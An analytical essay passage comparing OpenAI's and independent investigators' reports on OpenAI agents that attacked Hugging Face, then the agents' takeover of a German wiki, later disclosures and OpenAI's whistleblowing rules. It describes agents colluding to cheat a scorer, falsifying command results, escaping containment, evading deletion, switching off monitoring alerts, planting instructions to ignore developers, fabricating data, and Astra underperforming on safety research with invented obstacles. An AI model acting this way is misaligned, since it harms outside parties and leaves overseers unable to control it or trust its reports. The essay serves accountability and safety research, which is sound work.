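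The evidence that bonuses have this effect is mixed. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices anonymously. According to Safety+Health's *Fear of discipline may discourage injury reporting*, the survey found no relationship between rewards and reporting, but reporting was 50% less common where firms disciplined workers for being injured. The apprentices described their own workplaces, and firms that punish injured workers may also discourage reporting in other ways.

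A case study, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), did find that safety incentives indirectly reduced reporting. Some workers in the survey that ENR describes also said they had kept quiet for fear of losing such rewards. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found little research on the question, though several experts thought that some kinds of incentive programme affected reporting.

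The GAO review also describes programmes that reward workers for actions such as recommending safety improvements, rather than for low injury counts. A worker might earn such a reward with trivial suggestions, but he would not lose it by reporting a sprained wrist.

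## Two reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Medical insurance claims exposed the gaps in construction firms' injury logs, but readers of a company's account of its own failure seldom have a second source to compare it with. They had one on 26 August 2026, when the AI developer OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

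An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and looking for files. In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the test's problems were probably impossible to solve. Agents began leaving one another messages in a shared software store and worked together to find ways to cheat. They also reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and between 11 and 13 July they took credentials, private data and code from its systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and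 said so publicly the next day.

### Who wrote the reports, and on what terms

OpenAI names no authors in its technical report. Outside lawyers took part in the company's response, along with experts hired to help them, including the security company CrowdStrike.

The other report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and took part under a contract with METR. None of the three works for OpenAI. OpenAI asked for their analysis, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

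| | OpenAI's report | The investigators' report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 pages | 91 pages |
| Payment | OpenAI employed the staff and used outside advisers | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |
| Access | The company's own systems, records and staff | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers |
| Period | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all records from 7 July onwards |
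| Left out | A review of how OpenAI responds to such incidents, which was still under way | The safeguards, the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Who could delete text | OpenAI | OpenAI, which could delete anything not already public except a general description of the scope and terms |

The investigators asked for no money and used the free credits to analyse the records, so the credits were not a reward in the ordinary sense. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI had read theirs and writes that it informed its own analysis, so only OpenAI could have adjusted its text to match. The two reports still disagree on small facts, which suggests that nobody edited them to agree. For example, the investigators mention two working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

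OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software store on that day, and the second because it was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both the summary and the full report leave out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI's dates suit a study of the attack on Hugging Face, but they are too narrow for a study of when the company could have prevented it.

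The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration. Six resemble questions METR had proposed in a post on how to investigate such incidents. The seven questions did not cover three other subjects from that post: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had not gone back on a promise of a wider inquiry, since it had announced from the start that METR would assess "the model behavior observed during the incident", as quoted by The Decoder.

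OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misconduct. The question was sensible, and the evidence supports a yes, though a company might welcome that answer because it puts part of the blame on a test that other people designed. The test has 898 problems, and 198 of them have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board.

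### How much the investigators could check

The investigators first expected to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of the agents' messages to the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them.

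If OpenAI had wanted to limit what the investigators learned, it could have stopped there. They had already offered to publish with the gaps described, and OpenAI had accepted, saying that complete records would take much longer to gather. But it then collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and invited them back for a third visit. In the final set, they could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. They also learned on that visit that agents had falsified some of the records.

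OpenAI still supplied all the records. The investigators could not search its systems themselves, and they could not run the unreleased research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked the model away. They noticed no sign that anyone had altered the transcripts before handing them over, but relied partly on OpenAI's word for this. Their report therefore only partly verifies OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, published on 29 July, was more independent, but it drew on evidence from Hugging Face's systems and could not show what managers at OpenAI had known.

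The investigators also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The model's first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators ordered a second analysis, which suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Mistakes like these could make a report too mild even without pressure from the company under investigation.

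### The same points in both reports

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' motives | To cheat by finding or stealing solutions | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to deceive it |
| Start of the behaviour | First message on 12 May, with a detailed history from then on | Mention of May in passing, brief treatment of 26 June, and detail from 7 July |
| Failed safeguards | Unknown software flaws, indirect routes to the internet and unexpected cooperation between agents | Outside the scope |
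| Management decisions | A decision on 27 June not to stop a test, and leaders' lack of awareness in early July, without names or reasons | A brief account of the pause and restart, without an assessment |
| The agents' own words | One real message and one invented example, with no quoted reasoning | Many messages, up to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning and many paraphrases |

### The agents' reasons for the attack

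OpenAI treats the attack as a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a route the test's designers did not intend. It writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hardly needed solutions, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their problems. But the agents wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, a check OpenAI had not set up. They put most of their later effort into making their answers look honest, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer.

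To test this, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for recruitment. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It classed the scorer as the main reason for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the results carefully. An agent might also want another agent's records for either purpose. The two explanations therefore overlap more than the summaries suggest.

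The choice between the two explanations still matters for OpenAI's reputation. Stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, and OpenAI points out that reward hacking occurs in all the leading models. A joint effort by hundreds of agents to deceive a scorer is more worrying for a company that relies on automatic checks. OpenAI had read the investigators' conclusion before it published, but it may have kept an explanation that had been common since July, when The Decoder said the attack aimed to steal solutions. A few paragraphs later, OpenAI also discloses that agents tried to trick the scorer and tamper with their records, which it would probably have left out if it had wanted to hide the subject.

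The reports are harder to reconcile on whether that tampering worked. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had falsified the result of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to print "SPOOFTEST". Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after it was written, since a log can accurately record a false result. The investigators found no successful case of an agent changing a log that way either. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would probably not learn that false results had entered the transcripts. The wording favours the company, though a technical definition of "affected" would explain it just as well as a wish to reassure.

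### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI reports far more about the origins of the behaviour than the independent investigators do. It dates the agents' first message to 12 May, when an agent that could not reach a file asked whether any other agent had it. By 26 May agents had used the shared store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI also discloses that its training had rewarded some of this conduct. In one exercise, an agent broke into the place where a hidden reference program was kept, copied the program and earned a good score. More serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became much more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

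OpenAI also reports two embarrassing facts about its staff. On 27 June, staff responding to an alarm from a monitoring tool traced it to agents that were using the store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. When OpenAI investigated over the next two days, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

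Some staff had therefore known about the message board for more than a week while their leaders did not. Similarly, before the Challenger accident, the senior NASA officials in charge of the shuttle did not know about a launch constraint. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information did not reach its leaders. The responders may have thought the messages harmless, or may not have known whom to tell. OpenAI supports the second possibility when it writes that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and that it is now setting rules on who must be told. Staff might also have hesitated to interrupt a valuable research project, but no published evidence shows that anyone kept quiet for that reason or to protect their career.

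OpenAI's judgement of these events is vague. The company writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but doesn't specify which signals, how much earlier, or whether an earlier response would have protected Hugging Face. This is close to hedging, because almost any later finding would fit it. OpenAI had an innocent reason to be cautious, since it was still reviewing its response, and it may also have worried that a precise admission could help anyone who sued. The wording alone doesn't show whether the company was trying to avoid blame.

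OpenAI is much more exact about its new monitoring system, which reads the agents' written reasoning. It claims the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone with access to the records could test this claim. It also implies that the failure was avoidable, because OpenAI already monitored reasoning this way elsewhere, mainly when its staff used models for coding.

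### Safeguards that customers have

OpenAI claims in one heading of its report that tests like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". It attributes the escape to previously unknown software flaws, indirect network routes and cooperation it had not expected, and concludes that "certain existing controls needed to be strengthened". It does not say who approved the controls or whether anyone questioned them. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the shared store, so they did not need a software flaw to start leaving messages there.

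Elsewhere OpenAI compares the test with its commercial products. In early experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also stresses that the research model was never meant for release. This is relevant to customers, who need to know whether the products they use might do the same thing. But the comparison also favours OpenAI, because the attack happened in research, where OpenAI had left those protections off. A comparison with other developers' protections in similar tests would better show whether OpenAI had been careless, though OpenAI may not have had the data to make one.

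OpenAI did include one fact that weakens this reassurance. On 19 July another unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the store. That model came from the same family as Astra, the company's next model, although OpenAI says the two had different later training. The investigators could not examine whether the main research model had contributed to later products, for example by producing training data, because their agreement did not cover that question. OpenAI also deleted some details of how it had trained and used that model.

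### Quotations and trade secrets

Much of the difference in tone between the reports comes from what they quote. Wijk and colleagues show an agent discovering the message board and writing "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another agent acknowledges that the attack is outside its task but continues, giving the reason "peers doing it". The only real message in OpenAI's report is the harmless request for a file from May. OpenAI illustrated the agents' later communication with a made-up example about the answers to test questions. Forlini points out that OpenAI's staff had shown much more striking messages at a security conference three weeks earlier, so secrecy alone cannot explain their absence from the report. OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat them in a technical report.

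OpenAI said it limited the investigators' quotations to protect its intellectual property. Their private report to the company contained over 100 verbatim extracts of reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI has a real interest in limiting quotation, because competitors can use a model's reasoning to train their own models. It also removed figures on the size of the test and the agents' budgets, and details of how often its systems reset. The investigators considered the reset details unimportant for understanding the incident.

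They also negotiated a safeguard against hidden deletions, a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. The investigators wrote that it had not. This protects readers against omissions better than any arrangement in the USAID audits, where findings disappeared from public reports without any indication. But the statement cannot reveal a change of emphasis, and the investigators also made edits in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, clarity and tone.

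Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised OpenAI's account for leaving out the reasoning of its models and staff. Trade secrets could justify leaving out some of the models' reasoning, but they hardly explain why the account omits how the staff on duty reached their decision on 27 June. OpenAI may have wanted to shield employees from blame, as NASA does when it removes pilots' names from safety reports, but it could have done that and still given the employees' reasons. The investigators could not supply those reasons because the handling of the incident was outside their scope.

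Forlini noted another omission, the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents. The investigators say only in general terms that the instructions told agents to exploit one particular flaw and warned that any other method would fail. This summary shows that the agents went beyond their task, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether different wording might have restrained them. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the instructions.

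### The dispute over scope

Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy and forecasting, objected to the restricted terms. OpenAI chose the period, agreed to a short list of questions and could delete unpublished information. Some critics also complained that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation even though the investigators had no power to examine its safeguards. They would prefer investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States.

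In OpenAI's defence, its own investigation was still in progress, and the same staff had to answer questions, collect records and repair the damage. An inquiry into every safeguard would have taken much longer than six days. The investigators thanked the staff for their openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also listed its limits near the front of their report, so a careful reader would not mistake their silence about the safeguards for approval.

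The Wall Street Journal reported internal friction over the scope. Neither report mentions a dispute. If the newspaper is right, some people involved wanted different limits. The disagreement alone is not evidence of anyone's motives. A manager might argue for a narrow scope to avoid embarrassment, but also to protect trade secrets, avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit or publish sooner.

Of the differences between the reports, scope is still the one that incentives could most easily explain. Outsiders examined the agents' conduct, while OpenAI was left to report on its own. Outsiders were unlikely to verify its account of internal decisions, so an author who wanted to protect the company could have been vague about them at little risk. But OpenAI disclosed the decision of 27 June, which the independent report does not mention, and this does not fit a simple version of the explanation.

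### What the authors stood to gain

The investigators disclosed an incentive of their own. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators also worried that a damaging report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", although they stand by their findings.

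The investigators' position partly resembles that of the auditors in Gujarat before the reform, whose future work depended on the factories they inspected. The investigators received no fee, but OpenAI and other companies can refuse them access next time. However, an investigator may soften a report to benefit the public rather than to win another contract. Suppose a harsh passage would make companies 10 percentage points less likely to invite investigators after each of the next ten incidents. On average, there would be one fewer investigation. Someone who cared only about public safety might leave the passage out for that reason, and readers of the softened report would still get a milder account than the evidence justified.

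The drafts, which neither side has published, could show how far this went. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments or deletions four times. An outsider could compare the versions and count how many changes made OpenAI look better and how many made it look worse, as the Inspector General did with reports at US Central Command. Not every change would be evidence of distortion, because the investigators also learned a great deal between versions and some of OpenAI's comments corrected mistakes.

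OpenAI had obvious reasons to limit the damage to its reputation, and its lawyers had reasons to avoid admissions. These are the company's interests, and an employee can serve them without expecting a promotion. No public evidence shows what the people who wrote either report were rewarded for, or whether anyone's pay, promotion or next assignment depended on how the reports turned out. Nothing published so far justifies calling either report a case of career-driven distortion.

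## When AI developers disclosed incidents, and who decided

OpenAI could decide what to put in its report on the Hugging Face attack, but it could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had already announced it. When AI agents misbehave without doing obvious damage, the developer may be the only one who knows, in which case it also decides whether and when to tell anyone else.

### The agents on the German wiki

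DseWiki is a German-language programming website that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began filling it with posts in the spring of 2026. The Nightingale collective, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by agents. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published a report on 4 September.

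According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May and went on to make about 17,000 posts under thousands of names. They were working on timed tasks that required online research, and they used the wiki to share answers and sources. Some tried to work out how the test generated its questions to predict the next ones. Others shared ways around the limits on their internet access. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, so the agents made backups. On 19 June one agent warned that the deletions seemed to be in alphabetical order and pointed the others to a page whose name began with ZZZ.

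The researchers had good but indirect evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. About half of the names suggested a link to the company, though anyone could have chosen a name like "OpenAIResearcher". Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The strongest clue came on 21 June, when somebody on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki the way a person would. The edits stopped the next day. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

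### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Reuters reported the findings on the day they came out, with an account from inside the company. NDTV's syndicated copy, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, cites two people who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that efforts to widen OpenAI's investigation to a broader pattern of agent activity had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

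OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. It did not say in either statement when its leaders knew, nor did it say so when it confirmed the episode on 5 September.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet. The syndicated Reuters story describes resistance to a wider investigation but no pressure on anyone to stay silent. The difference matters because executives who decline to widen an inquiry may simply think it too broad, whereas silencing employees means giving them an order.

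If the visitors of 21 June were employees who understood what they were looking at, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki 75 days before the public did, but may not have told anyone senior. Six days after those visits, OpenAI's staff traced the agents' internal message board without their leaders learning of it.

Nolan reports that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer their questions. The refusal is more significant if OpenAI's officials already knew about the wiki, since they had been asked directly about such cases. Only the date the Commission withheld could settle whether they knew.

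### Misalignment as a research question

OpenAI explained its silence in a post on X: "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question." Misalignment is behaviour that people did not intend an AI system to have. OpenAI had usually described it in research publications and in system cards, the documents it issues with new models.

OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and followed its usual procedure for those. It announced its agents' part in the attack the day after finding evidence of it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack "a significant security incident". OpenAI saw the wiki as more of the misalignment it had already described in research on its coding agents and in safety notes on an earlier model.

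The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this distinction as real. Hugging Face had lost data, while the wiki had mainly gained unwanted pages, and the wiki incident fitted neither reporting category in the European code of practice that OpenAI had signed. The explanation also shows how the news could have stalled, since an employee who files an event as a research finding has no particular reason to call the colleagues who notify victims.

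It works less well for the weeks after July. By then OpenAI knew that agents that used a message board to cheat on a test could go on to attack another company. A DseWiki moderator was also spending time cleaning up after the agents, and a research paper published months later would have been of little use to him. In September OpenAI said it was still notifying parties whom its models had affected in less significant ways, so it had come to accept that some website owners should hear from it even without a security breach.

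Classifying the wiki as research suited OpenAI, because it then didn't have to tell anyone outside the company promptly. That doesn't show that anyone chose the category for that reason. Reuters's sources suggest a wish to avoid a second scandal during the first, which would be the company's interest. No published account mentions an employee who stayed quiet to win or keep a job.

### The framework of 16 September

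Volunteers kept searching for affected sites after the wiki report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, joined them within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers soon identified several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages or shared data without permission. OpenAI probably could not have kept the remaining sites secret.

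On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six case reports. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how a case moves through the company.

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it.
3. The case goes on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. A larger investigation takes longer, and this track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties.
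4. OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends. Security, legal obligations or the need to let others fix a flaw first can delay the details.
5. An employee who wants a case disclosed, but whom the reviewers overrule, can take it to senior leaders.

Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any of these steps. The company says it will lean towards publishing when unsure how much a case matters, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. For now, its staff apply the criteria and its senior leaders hear appeals. If Reuters's sources are right, an appeal might not have helped with the wiki, because senior people were keeping it quiet.

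If OpenAI had applied these targets to the wiki case and started counting on 22 June, when the edits stopped, six business days would have ended on 30 June and 12 on about 9 July. Both dates fall before the attack on Hugging Face, and a public warning might have led other companies to check for similar activity. But OpenAI did not own DseWiki, so it could well have put the case on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no number of days. The promise of a first notice would then have mattered more than either target.

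A company can also meet every target and still take months if the time is counted from when reviewers classify a case, rather than from when an employee first sees the behaviour.

### The first six cases

Fried and Sabin summarise the cases that OpenAI published with the framework.

- An unreleased model related to Astra put instructions into the summaries it wrote for its own later use. Some directed it to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
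- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code on the website GitHub for exposed API keys, which work like passwords for online services, and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the company earnings it needed, it made them up.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites, in October and January, without asking the user.
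- Models used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers during training.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites so that others could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

The message board was already partly known, since OpenAI's August report had described agents leaving messages in a shared store. The other cases seem to have caused little harm outside the company, and outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them. Publishing them counts in OpenAI's favor, because a company that disclosed only what others were about to expose would have had no reason to do so.

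OpenAI said it had observed the six incidents in the last six months, but the first uploads took place in October, about 11 months before the disclosure. If both statements are exact, nobody at OpenAI noticed those uploads until mid-March at the earliest, which would be a failure of monitoring. If "six months" was only approximate, the company may have known for longer and delayed disclosing them.

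Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was publishing voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standard. He hoped the reports would help shape shared standards and regulation. A company that writes the first standard can also influence how strict later ones are, though this would give it a reason to disclose incidents rather than hide them. Benton (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that some European legislators had called on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

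### Disclosures since September

OpenAI has since published at least three more accounts. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI did not regard any of this as a breach.

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal system for detecting misbehaviour. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". Publishing at that stage fits its promise not to wait until it understood everything.

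OpenAI's disclosure of 4 November includes the date the problem surfaced, which is rare. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, recounts that some OpenAI researchers noticed on 20 August that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added needless preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported technical obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days until switching to another model. OpenAI told the public 76 days after that first observation, and about two months after it began releasing Astra to customers.

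OpenAI had a sound reason not to publish in August, because a few frustrated researchers could have been unlucky or mistaken. It tested Astra on pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the scored items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The previous model did almost equally well on both. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. Tests like these take time, but OpenAI could have published a first notice while they continued, to warn customers who were using Astra for safety research.

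The table sets out what is known about OpenAI's incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to public file-hosting sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unknown | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Posts on DseWiki | 24 May to 22 June | Unknown, but visits from its network began on 21 June | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
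| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| The other five cases in the first batch | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September, though OpenAI had described similar message boards in August | OpenAI |
| Use of US government websites | Exact dates unknown | Unknown | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Weakened monitoring alerts | Unknown | Unknown | October | OpenAI |
| Astra's poor work on safety research | Start unknown | First signs on 20 August | 4 November | OpenAI |

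Outsiders can calculate how long OpenAI took to disclose only two of the seven cases in the table. It took one day to disclose the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already announced, and 76 days to disclose the Astra problem, which nobody outside was asking about. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Astra problem was much harder to confirm. For the other five, OpenAI could show whether it was prompt by publishing the date an employee first raised each case.

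The last two rows count against the idea that OpenAI discloses only under threat of exposure, because volunteers who can find posts on a public wiki cannot see a company's internal alerts or its researchers' wasted afternoons. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for sharing its reports even when they make it look terrible. Such praise gives developers some reward for candour, though it may be small compared with the harm from alarming customers and regulators.

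The published cases are also a tiny selection. Mother Jones relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors or other safeguards. Most arose in tests that the companies ran to provoke such behaviour, and sources knew of no tangible harm from most of the incidents. No company could write a careful report on each, so somebody has to choose which to publish. Readers cannot tell whether the published cases are typical, unusually serious or unusually easy to explain.

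### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

Astra's poor work came to light because researchers complained. OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag most of the affected sessions, according to the company's report, as quoted by Mowshowitz. The framework also starts with an employee flagging a case, so it depends on what employees expect to happen to them if they do.

OpenAI employees' formal protection is the company's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person. Employees can report anonymously through a channel run by the compliance team. They may also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

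The policy treats concerns about AI safety differently from reports of misconduct. For misconduct, investigators gather documents and interview those involved. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thought OpenAI should have told the public about the wiki could therefore have heard back, perhaps truthfully, that the right people had considered it, without any change to the decision.

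The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies, had reviewed an earlier version. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged the expanded policy the most comprehensive among leading AI developers and found that it addressed eight of 13 recommendations at least in part. At the time, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies. But AIWI found no binding language to make the promise against retaliation enforceable beyond existing law, no clear independence from lawyers and executives, and no way to appeal. The September framework partly fills the last gap, but only for disputes over disclosure.

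AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law, and warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't show this, because it leaves out people who reported by each route and faced no retaliation. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers reported internally and accounted for 90% of the retaliation cases, an internal whistleblower would be less than half as likely to face retaliation as an external one.

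### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives both sides.

All three had argued for keeping AI systems' written reasoning visible to people. In August Balesni and others proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Balesni discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had also authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Korbak worked with the investigators on OpenAI's behalf and had complained internally that they would not get enough access. Mia Glaese,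 the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information published claims about how Astra worked, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspect and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

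OpenAI says that an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that the company dismissed no one "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It added that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

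In Wang's case, she said OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

The written rules partly support OpenAI. Its January policy, which predates the dispute by months, lists unauthorised communication channels and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The outside bodies it names for protected reports are public authorities, not research groups or newspapers. OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to worry about disappearing messages. The Next Web reports that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, though the company is not known to have given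 this as a reason.

A company can use a real rule as a pretext by enforcing it only against people it wants to remove. Korbak said that disappearing messages were a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. His suspicion would be more credible if many of his colleagues had used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's account would be more credible if it routinely dismissed people for doing so, including people who had never criticised anything. Neither side has published such a comparison. The timing fits both explanations, since the three were in contact with the suspected leaker because of their safety work.

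Korbak also said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from a man in dispute with his former employer, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI acted properly. Suppose an employee has noticed something like the wiki and wants to ask an outside expert whether it is serious. He knows three people who dealt with outsiders lost their jobs, but not exactly which act OpenAI considered a violation. He can avoid the same risk by staying silent, and no one would notice that he had.

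He could still use the internal channel, so the dismissals won't necessarily reduce the number of cases employees flag. They are more likely to discourage employees from talking to people who could contradict the company's judgement of those cases. Clearer permission might help, and Korbak has asked for rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, the research group that took part in the Hugging Face inquiry, access much like an employee's. At the time, it said its own employees should share information with them except in listed categories, such as the design of its models.

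### What listed companies tell investors

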